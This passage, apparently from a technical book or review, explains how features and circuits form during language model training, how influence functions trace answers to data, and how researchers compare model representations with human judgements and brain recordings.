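The network had learned the general method well before it answered new questions correctly. The delay came from the memorized answers, which were still interfering.

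Nanda's team attributes the change to weight decay, a common addition to the training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They used a rate of 0.1% per step, so a weight that did nothing to lower the loss would halve about every 700 steps. Weight decay favoured the angle method because it needs smaller weights than memorization does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. When there was enough training data, training and test loss fell together, with no delay.

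A jump can come partly from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, $p^5$ rises from 3% to 59%. According to Kendiukhov, some researchers explain the sudden abilities of larger models this way, while others still find jumps with smoother measures. Scoring can't be the whole explanation for the addition network, because its test loss, a smooth measure, also dropped suddenly.

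The two measures are seriously limited because the team could define them only after working out how the trained network computed its answers, and networks with different random starting values used different frequencies. The team also could not predict when the jump would come.

### When induction heads appear

The best-known sudden change in language models during training is the formation of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses the preceding text.

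Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap between the model's loss at position 50 and its lower loss at position 500 grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

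To test whether the correlation was causal, the team changed the architecture so that each head could mix information about the previous token into its keys, the vectors it uses to decide where to attend. This lets a single layer do the job of an induction head. With this change, one-layer models developed the ability, and models with more layers developed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also removed almost all of the advantage.

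The evidence for large models is weaker. The team did not ablate heads in its full-scale models. Apart from a few runs on a different dataset, all the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order. A score could also stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes later in training.

Learning a simpler method can delay learning a better one, as it did in the addition network. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The models first gave all tokens equal probability, then predicted whichever tokens were common in the sequence, and then quickly switched to predicting the tokens that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The paper finds evidence that relying on common tokens delayed this last step.

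In newer models, more complicated uses of context develop later than simple copying. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 on prompts with labelled examples. Both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested. Sometime between 315 and 839 billion tokens of training, the smaller model learned not to copy when no label was repeated. Only the larger model learned to retrieve a label by its class, which it could do by 630 billion tokens.

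*What do Language Models Learn and When?* sampled its models about every 20 billion tokens, which could miss a change as brief as the one Olsson's team saw. The first checkpoint came after 21 billion tokens, so the study cannot show when copying began.

### Features across checkpoints

To follow features through training, researchers have to recognise the same feature in different checkpoints. Separate sparse autoencoders would each learn their own dictionary, so Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder. It reads the activations $a^{\theta}$ of all chosen checkpoints $\theta$ at once and writes a single list of entries $z$, from which each checkpoint has its own decoder:

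$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\theta} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero. Because training penalises nonzero entries, a feature missing from a checkpoint has a decoder vector of almost zero length there. The vector's length at each checkpoint therefore shows how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature.

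Ge's team tracked features across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. In the first thousand steps, the models mostly learned how common each token is and which tokens follow which. Most features began to form around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens, and their directions before and after that point were nearly perpendicular. Most features then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. For comparison, a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in 21 of the 32, or about 66%.

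Simple features tended to come first. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when the features peaked, so timing explains only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. In the larger model, features for the previous token appeared at steps 1,000 to 5,000, and those for induction and wider context mostly at steps 10,000 to 100,000. The induction features appeared later than Olsson's induction heads, but Ge's team was dating dictionary entries in one middle layer, not attention heads.

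*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also finds that the main changes happen early. In two small Pythia models, features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. By the end of that first 1%, a group of about 50 lasting features was largely fixed, and removing them together did far more damage than removing the same number of other features.

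A model can keep changing after its test scores level off. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed about the same until training ended at 286 billion. The team estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer at three checkpoints and expressed the contributions as shares of their sum.

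| Feature in Pythia-1B | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The model therefore relied on different features at 4 and 286 billion tokens, but its accuracy was similar, so you couldn't see the change from test scores alone. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features often served one language early in training and more often served several later. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, perhaps because their agreement rules are more complicated.

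Some patterns recur across training runs. *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites work showing that models acquire skills in a broadly similar order even when their random starting values, model family or mix of training text differ. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that features for particular subjects emerge at thresholds in training time and model size.

### A neuron that grew

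The neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" is an example of a kind of growth that Cammarata proposed in a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons during training. He now says he has found it everywhere he has looked.

The training rule suggests why a neuron might grow in this way. For a neuron with input weights $w^{\mathrm{in}}$ and activation $n = g(x \cdot w^{\mathrm{in}})$, the slope is

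$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w^{\mathrm{in}}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\; g'(x \cdot w^{\mathrm{in}})\; x$$

With a ReLU, $g'$ is zero whenever the sum is negative, so a token changes the input weights only if the neuron is already active on it. The weights change along $x$, the vector at that position. The neuron for "iy" is active on "diy", so training can adjust it to respond to whatever else the stream represents there, such as home repairs. That may be enough to make it slightly active on "do it yourself", and further training can strengthen the response. Current models use smoother functions than the ReLU, so this is only a rough account.

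Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and one neuron's history does not show how common such growth is. To find that out, researchers would have to pick neurons at random, before knowing what they turn into, and follow them all through training.

### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would differ if one training example had been left out. Retraining without the example would measure this difference directly, but nobody can do that for every example.

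Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and training fits it to the numbers 1, 2 and 9 by minimising the average of $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The result is their mean, 4. Without the 9 it would be 1.5, a change of −2.5. We can estimate this change without refitting by dividing the slope of the loss on the 9, which is $4 - 9 = -5$, by the number of examples, 3, and by the second derivative of the average loss, 1. This gives −1.67. With thousands of examples, the estimate would be much closer to the true change.

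For a network, the influence of a training example $z$ on the loss for a test example $z'$ is, up to scaling,

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $H$ would have about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ entries, so researchers must approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also point out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely so for neural networks.

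Removing one example may also be the wrong way to measure its influence. If two documents teach the same fact, the model may still learn it when either one is removed, so both would get a low score. The capped sum has the same problem, since removing either unit alone has no effect.

Sindlinger's team ran the first controlled test of influence functions on language model pretraining. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others on the same data without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction or support certain facts. They selected test questions that only the model trained on all the data got right, and checked whether the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each question were of the kind they had removed.

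The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts. Many of the sentences that didn't count were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For a fact such as the capital of France, most of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. The count for facts was strict because a sentence had to mention both names, although the team had also removed many sentences that mentioned only one.

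Facts are also hard to trace to particular sentences. Removing the supporting sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy on the facts Wikipedia covers only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model could get most of those answers without them.

Earlier results on larger models, which Sindlinger and colleagues summarise, are no better. In models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Another study found that ordinary keyword search was better at finding text that states a fact.

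Influence functions can therefore suggest which texts to examine, but a high score does not show that a text caused an answer. Retraining without the text is a better test, but it takes a lot of computation even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study grammar and spent about 5,700 GPU-hours on retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make.

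A scientist who only wants to know whether the test questions were in a model's training data can search that data, if the developer has published it.

### Whether training is easier to explain than the result

Kendiukhov argues that how a model's abilities form may be a more fundamental question than what they are in the finished model, partly because developers who understood the process could step in during training. Olsson and colleagues argue more modestly that large models have too many layers and neurons for researchers to work out their circuits directly, so watching the circuits form can provide indirect evidence, much as neuroscientists learn from how brains develop.

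The broad course of training seems easier to describe. Models learn common tokens before grammar, and copying before more abstract uses of context, but this order doesn't explain how they compute their answers. To explain that, researchers have mostly worked backwards from the finished network. Nanda's team needed to know the finished algorithm to recognise its early stages, and Olsson's team could design their change to the architecture because they already knew how an induction head works. Early checkpoints aren't necessarily simpler either. Bayazit's team found that features in early checkpoints were generally harder to interpret than later ones.

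Two networks with the same parameters compute the same thing, whatever their training histories, so a claim about what a model does now has to be tested on the current model. The training history is needed to explain why the model uses one method rather than another that would work equally well on the training data. In the addition network, weight decay was the reason. Nobody has a comparably complete explanation for a method that a large language model uses.

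## Comparing model representations with human ones

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, whether or not it represents the world as people do. But it learns from text that people wrote, so its representations might resemble theirs. Researchers call the degree of similarity representational alignment, which is different from whether an AI's goals match human wishes. Scientists who offer a model as a theory of the mind often cite this similarity as evidence.

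### Three measures of similarity

No unit in a model corresponds to a particular spot in the brain, so researchers can't compare models and brains unit by unit. Instead, they present the same items to both and compare the patterns of responses across items.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. Researchers measure how far apart each pair of items is in each system and then correlate the two lists. The distances can come from activations, brain recordings or people's ratings. Here is an example with three items:

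| Pair | Human distance | Human rank | Model distance | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| dog–car | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| cat–car | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1. With $n$ pairs and rank differences $d$, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times 8} = 0.5$$

Three of the six possible orderings would score at least this well, so real studies need many more objects. A set of 48 objects gives 1,128 pairs.

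Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the vectors themselves. After subtracting the average vector, researchers multiply each item's vector with every other item's, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives one table of similarities per system, $K$ and $L$, and CKA measures how well the tables line up:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

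The human distances in the example fit on a line, with the cat at 0, the dog at 1 and the car at 5. The model's distances fit in a plane, with the cat at (0, 0), the car at (5, 0) and the dog at (−0.7, 1.87). CKA for these positions is 0.88. The rank correlation was only 0.5 because the dog–car and cat–car distances are ranked in the opposite order in the model. CKA is higher because it depends mostly on the largest distances, and the car is far from both animals in both sets of positions.

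Linear prediction is the usual method for brain recordings. Researchers fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to the signal from each place in the brain:

$$\hat{y} = Xw + b, \qquad w, b \text{ chosen to minimise } \lVert y - Xw - b\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

$X$ has one row of activations per item, $y$ contains the measured responses, and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Without the penalty, two coordinates and a constant could reproduce any three responses exactly, so a good fit to dog, cat and car would be uninformative. Researchers must compute the score on items they left out of the fit.

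Each measure ignores something. RSA with ranks ignores how much larger one distance is than another. Rotating the whole space changes neither RSA nor CKA, so neither depends on which neuron represents what. CKA also gives little weight to anything that accounts for a small part of the variance, such as the words that the Jacobian lens picks up, even though changing those words can change a model's answer. Linear prediction can find a small signal like this, but it ignores everything in the model that doesn't help predict the brain signal. All three produce a single number, and *Back to the Feature* objects that this number shows that two systems are aligned but not which features are responsible.

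### Odd-one-out judgements

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied this task to 1,854 everyday objects, which can form about 1.06 billion sets of three. The researchers had 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people and gave the same sets to two models. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short definitions, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs.

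The team represented each object by 66 non-negative weights, one per dimension, and adjusted the weights until they predicted the choices. Two objects count as similar if they have large weights on the same dimensions. Most dimensions were easy to label, for example as "animal-related" or "food-related". The team then tested how well the weights predicted new choices by the same system.

| Whose choices | Correctly predicted | Noise ceiling |
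|---|---|---|
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |

Guessing would score 33.3%. The noise ceiling is the best score any method could reach, given that people and models don't always answer the same question the same way.

These scores show that each system's choices follow a stable structure, but the structures could still differ. Du and colleagues therefore compared the dimensions. Of Gemini's 66 dimensions, 42 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human one, as did 31 of GPT-3.5's. The team also reports that all three systems shared 38 dimensions, but this count used a threshold of 0.2, and at that correlation one dimension explains only 4% of the variance in the other.

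People's choices depended partly on colour, with separate dimensions for white, red and black. GPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colour or shape. Gemini had some for shape but none for specific colours, although it had been given the photographs. The models divided things more finely by kind than people did, for example into vegetables and fruit, or livestock and wild animals.

The result also depends on whether researchers ask a model or look inside it. For Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts images, similarities based on its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's. Similarities based on its activations had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's, and 0.38 with those based on its answers. These activations came from the part that processes images, before the language model, which may explain some of the gap. For Llama 3.1, which had only text, the correlations with people's similarities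 were about the same for answers and activations (0.51 and 0.49).

### Senses, movement and typical birds

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied what models miss when they learn mainly from text. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales covered properties such as emotional arousal or size. Others measured how much a person experiences a thing through each of six senses, or by moving each of five parts of the body.

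The benchmark was how well one person's ratings matched another's. On scales unrelated to the senses or movement, models matched a person about as well as another person did in 16 of 28 comparisons. This fell to 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six matches came from GPT-4. Distances between words, calculated from all the ratings in a group of scales, showed the same general decline. These distances matter because single scales can mislead, as when pasta and roses both rate high for smell although pasta is more like noodles.

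GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, which Xu and colleagues link to its training on images. The strength of a scale's relation to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so images may not be the cause. These models are several generations old, and GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 suggests newer ones could match people more closely.

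People also see some members of a category as more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychology data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. It grouped each model's vectors with k-means and measured how much the groups overlapped with human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. The best layers averaged about 0.55. But how typical people found an item correlated only weakly with how close its vector was to that of its category name, at below 0.2 for most models.

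The team also measured how models and people trade detail for simplicity. Their score adds two costs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c N_c \log_2 N_c}_{\text{complexity}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c \rVert^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

$N$ is the number of items, $N_c$ the number in category $c$, $e_i$ an item's vector and $\bar e_c$ the average vector in its category. Eight items in two groups of four have a complexity of 1 bit, or 3 bits if each item has its own group. Small groups have higher complexity but less spread. The models' groups had a lower total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues interpret this as models compressing aggressively while people keep richer categories that are more useful for reasoning.

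The comparison favours the models, because k-means chooses groups to keep the spread small, and people didn't form categories like "furniture" for that purpose. So the lower total is weak evidence about how models use concepts. The weak match on typicality is more informative, but it was measured from distances between vectors, and a model could still rate a robin as more typical than a penguin if asked.

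### Predicting brain activity

To compare a language model with the brain, researchers record brain activity while people read or listen to a text. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and electrocorticography records electrical signals directly from the brain's surface. The researchers give the model the same text and use its activations to predict the recordings.

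Brain recordings are noisy, so these studies also need a noise ceiling. *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025) describes one way to estimate it, which is to split the listeners randomly into two halves and predict one half's brain activity from the other's. If this gives a correlation of 0.4 and the model reaches 0.3, researchers report 75% of the ceiling. A score of 100% means the model predicts a brain as well as other people's brains do. A model that reaches a ceiling of 0.4 still leaves 84% of the variance in the signal unexplained.

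In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 models predicted brain responses in three datasets, and GPT-2 XL reached 100% of the noise ceiling on one of them. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain better, and even untrained transformers did surprisingly well. They took this as evidence that the brain also predicts upcoming words. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same datasets and found much simpler explanations for the results.

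One problem was that Schrimpf's team, in the earlier study, had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring sentences get similar responses whatever their content. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains only information about which moments are close together in time. With random assignment, it predicted brain responses about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they held out whole passages, the time-only model predicted nothing, and GPT-2 XL did worse than before but still outperformed it.

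They then asked how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success simpler features could account for. These features were the position in the text and the number of words per unit of time, plus word embeddings for the first dataset. If the simple features alone explain 9% of the variance, GPT-2 XL alone 10%, and both together 11%, then GPT-2 XL adds 2 points to the simple features. The simple features therefore account for the other 8 of its 10 points, or 80%.

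| Dataset | Random test items: share accounted for by closeness in time | Whole passages held out: share accounted for by simple features |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages (MRI, 10 people) | over 80% | over 85% |
| Reading sentences (electrodes, 5 people) | over 50% | over 80% |
| Listening to stories (MRI, 5 people) | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

For an untrained GPT-2 XL, position and word rate accounted for over 98% in all three datasets. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) explain how a network with random weights can represent position and word rate. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector for each position, so sentences at the same place in a passage get similar activations. The activation function in its MLPs also turns random inputs into outputs that are positive on average, so when researchers add up the activations of all the words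 in a sentence, the total grows with the sentence's length.

The link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity also disappeared when Hadidi's team held out whole passages and compared only models that take context into account. They limit this conclusion to the three datasets and note that larger studies with longer stories often do find the link. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one assigned test items at random.

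Samuel Nastase, who works on such studies himself, agreed with the criticism of random assignment when he reviewed an earlier version of the paper (*Open reviews*, 2025). But he warned that readers might take it as a reason to dismiss the whole field, and pointed out that many studies already control for features such as word rate. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), for example, separates out the effects of sound and word rate.

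An overlap with a simple feature also doesn't show that the brain responds to that feature. In the sentence dataset, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, apparently as the reader builds up the meaning. Word position predicts this rise, so removing everything that position predicts may also remove part of what researchers want to study. Hadidi's team acknowledges this possibility for both reading datasets.

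Other results suggest that the similarity is real but reveals little about how the brain computes. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found the similarity in Mandarin, English and French, but neither how surprising each word was nor how much the model compressed its input explained which layers predicted the brain best. The paper suggests that the scores may mostly reflect the meanings of words, which the model and the brain both represent. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* found that context matters too. When people looked at photographs, a language model's vectors for whole captions matched activity in visual areas better than the average of its vectors for the separate words did.

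*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set the strictest standard. A model had to predict the brain better than a series of control features, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, get worse in the expected way when one of its mechanisms was removed, and come close to the noise ceiling. None of the 146 cases passed. But only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test gave a positive correlation even before controls, so the method may have worked poorly with these models and recordings. In one of the three main datasets, one person's brain activity also failed the similarity test when compared with another's, so a model could hardly have passed it there.

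### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If models and people do represent things similarly, one possible reason is that they learn about the same world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed a general version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's view that what we see are shadows of a single reality. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The same world lies behind photographs, texts and other kinds of data.
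2. A model that predicts its data well has to represent regularities of that world, such as which things tend to occur together.
3. As models grow and learn more tasks, fewer representations are good enough for all of them, and larger models are more likely to find one of these.
4. Therefore, as models improve, their representations become more alike, whatever their design or kind of data.

The first premise is true, but each kind of data leaves things out. Text rarely describes how it feels to use your torso, and in Xu's study models did badly on scales of this kind. Huh's team also recognised that text and images contain different information. Still, language contains more than one might expect. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represent colours much as sighted people do.

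The second premise seems right for broad categories, and even simple models satisfy it. In Shani's comparison, word embeddings from the early 2010s, built from which words occur together, matched human groupings about as well as current models did. But people wrote the training text and chose what to mention. If a language model and a person agree that robins and sparrows belong together, the model may have learned how people describe the world rather than found the same structure independently.

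Shani's results also count against the third premise, at least for similarity to people. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 on human categories, at least as high as models a hundred times larger. This evidence is indirect, because the hypothesis is mainly about models becoming similar to one another. Zhong and colleagues' modular-addition networks are more direct evidence, because only some of them arranged the numbers in circles, even though every question had exactly one right answer. A defender could reply that these networks had a single task, while the premise depends on there being many tasks.

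*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgements in vision and in language converge, and that models based on language models explain these judgements best. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that when language models had to infer concepts from text, their representations converged on a shared structure that predicted human judgements and resembled patterns of brain activity.

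Huh's team measured the similarity of two models mainly by how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both. Similarity between language and vision models rose as the language models improved, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

CKA would be a poor choice for testing the hypothesis, because it can make large models look similar even when they aren't. Suppose we fill two tables with independent random numbers, each with $n$ rows for items and $p$ columns for activations. The expected CKA is roughly

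$$\frac{p}{n + p + 1}$$

With 1,000 items, the CKA score expected by chance is 0.43 for tables with 768 columns, the width of GPT-2 small's running vector, and 0.88 for tables with 7,168 columns, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A researcher who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that larger models converge. Shuffling the items in one table gives an estimate of this chance score, and a corrected formula for CKA removes most of the error.

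### A workspace like that of conscious access

The comparisons so far measure how similarly two systems arrange the same items. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee's team at Anthropic instead compared what certain representations do. They argue that the concepts the Jacobian lens picks up play a role in Claude similar to the one conscious information plays in people.

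Their comparison comes from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately and without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace the other processes can read. People can then report it, hold it in mind, reason with it and use it for new tasks. Most of what the brain does stays outside the workspace. This kind of consciousness, called access consciousness, is defined by function, and Gurnee's team takes no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

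The team selected the representations using only one criterion, that the model could put them into words, then tested whether they had the other properties. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7, though neither number appeared in the sentence. When the team suppressed the representations, Claude still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The representations also interact with more of the model's weights than other directions do, as expected if many processes use them.

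Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory replied in detail. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark. They agree that the representations can be reported, are available to many processes, make up only a small part of the whole, and matter for deliberate reasoning but not for routine tasks. Several other features of the human workspace are missing or uncertain:

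| | Human workspace, according to the theory | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-none, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus | Early layers represent an ambiguous input as ambiguous, and later ones settle on one reading. Nobody has yet tested inputs of gradually increasing strength. |
| Capacity | Three or four items in working memory | About 25 tokens, but probably only around six separate ideas |
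| Location | Probably special neurons with long connections | Directions in the same units that represent everything else |
| Duration | Loops between brain areas keep the information active | One pass through the layers per token, although each new token becomes input for the next |
| Body and memory | A body, and lasting memories of events | No body, and conversations do not change the weights |

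Dehaene and Naccache don't think the location matters much for whether a machine could be conscious. They consider the lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference, and add that Claude probably has no sense of being a continuous self, because it lacks a body and lasting memories.

The two neuroscientists also proposed experiments based on tests of consciousness in people, and Gurnee's team ran some of them. In one, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude fail about five times as often when it had to avoid the name. Similarly, people seem to need conscious control to hold back an automatic response.

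This is better evidence than a list of similarities, because the theory suggested the test and the result could have contradicted it. However, the reply came out of several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, so it is not a fully independent review. Nobody has repeated these experiments on people with comparable recordings, either. The experiments show that the two systems divide their work in a similar way, but they could still do that work through different steps.

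### From similar geometry to the same computation

Some researchers go further and take the similarities between networks and brains as evidence that the two have converged on the same algorithms. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?* reviews the case for this view. However, networks small enough to calculate by hand show that two systems can have similar representational geometry but use different algorithms, or use the same algorithm but have different geometry.

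Two networks can have identical hidden representations but compute different functions. The exclusive-or network and its variant for "at least one" differ only in one output weight, so their hidden activations are the same for every input. Comparing the hidden layers with RSA or CKA would therefore give a perfect score of 1, and linear prediction from one to the other would be exact.

Two networks can also have opposite geometries and use the same algorithm. For example, two networks might both add modulo 5 by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. If one uses frequency 1, neighbouring numbers such as 0 and 1 are 72 degrees apart, and numbers that differ by 2 are 144 degrees apart. If the other uses frequency 2, these distances are swapped, so the rank correlation between the two networks' distances is −1. Comparing only the distances would miss the shared algorithm.

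Vision researchers have some protection against such errors because they know in what order several brain areas process an image. They can check whether a network's early layers match early areas and its later layers match later ones. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that no such reference exists for language. Neuroscientists do not even agree on the boundaries of Broca's area, one of the best-known language regions. The paper concludes that there is currently no criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

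A better way to test whether models and people share a mechanism is to propose its steps first, as Vilas and colleagues recommend. Researchers would write down an algorithm that makes a prediction other algorithms would not, such as which mistakes will occur, and then test both the model and people against it. In a model, researchers can also swap one concept for another, as Gurnee's team did with "spider" and "ant", but Dehaene and Naccache write that such an experiment is still a dream in neuroscience.

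## Teaching models human concepts, and learning new ones from them

Most people would say a lizard is more like a fish than like a leaf, because lizards and fish are both animals. An image-recognition network may represent a photograph of a lizard as more similar to one of a leaf, because the colours and textures match. Researchers have tried to close such gaps by training models on human judgements and by teaching people what models have learned.

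### Training image models on human judgements

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger networks were better at naming the objects in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, but did not consistently match people's judgements of similarity more closely. The training objective affected this match more than size did.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) therefore trained image models directly on people's judgements. They used the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that Du's team had compared with language models' choices. These cover only 1,854 photographs, so the team first built a teacher model that could imitate people's choices on other photographs.

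For the teacher, they took a large image model and fitted one linear transformation of its output vectors, $x' = Wx + b$. The model's similarity for a pair of images is the product of their transformed vectors, and softmax turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities:

$$q_{ab} = \frac{e^{\,x'_a \cdot x'_b}}{\sum_{\text{pairs}} e^{\,x'_i \cdot x'_j}}, \qquad L = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p \,\log\frac{p}{q}$$

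Here $q_{ab}$ is the model's probability that $a$ and $b$ are the most similar pair, which makes the third image the odd one out, and $p$ is the share of people who would choose that pair. Suppose the similarities are 2 for lizard and leaf, 1 for lizard and fish, and 0 for fish and leaf. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If 10%, 85% and 5% of people would choose these pairs, the loss is 0.84, and training reduces it by moving the lizard towards the fish. (The team estimated the shares with a statistical model, because the data contain only single choices.)

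The teacher matched 61.7% of people's choices on test triplets, where the noise ceiling was 66.7%. It then labelled 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs that no person had judged, and the team fine-tuned several other image models on these labels. To test the fine-tuned models, the team collected new human choices of three kinds.

| Choice | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
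|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two images of one class and one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The gain was largest for broad categories, where the models had been worst. Some of the models' scores exceed the agreement among people because the team compared the models with the most common answer. If three people in five give that answer, a model can match it every time, but a person picked at random matches it only three times in five.

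The fine-tuned models were also better at tasks unrelated to human similarity judgments. They did better than the original models in 32 of 40 cases at learning new categories from one labelled photograph per category. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because they mislead image models. These gains are more informative than the closer match with people, because the training aimed for that match. For the same reason, the match isn't evidence that networks come to resemble people on their own.

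Muttenthaler and colleagues list several remaining differences between their models and people. The models ignore context, although two objects can seem more or less alike depending on what is next to them. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that adding context brings even these aligned models closer to people. Training also aims to match an average person, although judgements may differ between individuals and cultures. Finally, people make mistakes that a model should not copy.

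### Language models trained on human answers

Muttenthaler's team suspects that language models have a similar weakness, because next-token training mainly teaches them to tell likely words apart. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) adds a second training objective based on sets of words for the same concept. The resulting models agreed more closely with people about which sentences are similar, and the agreement increased as the new objective was given more weight.

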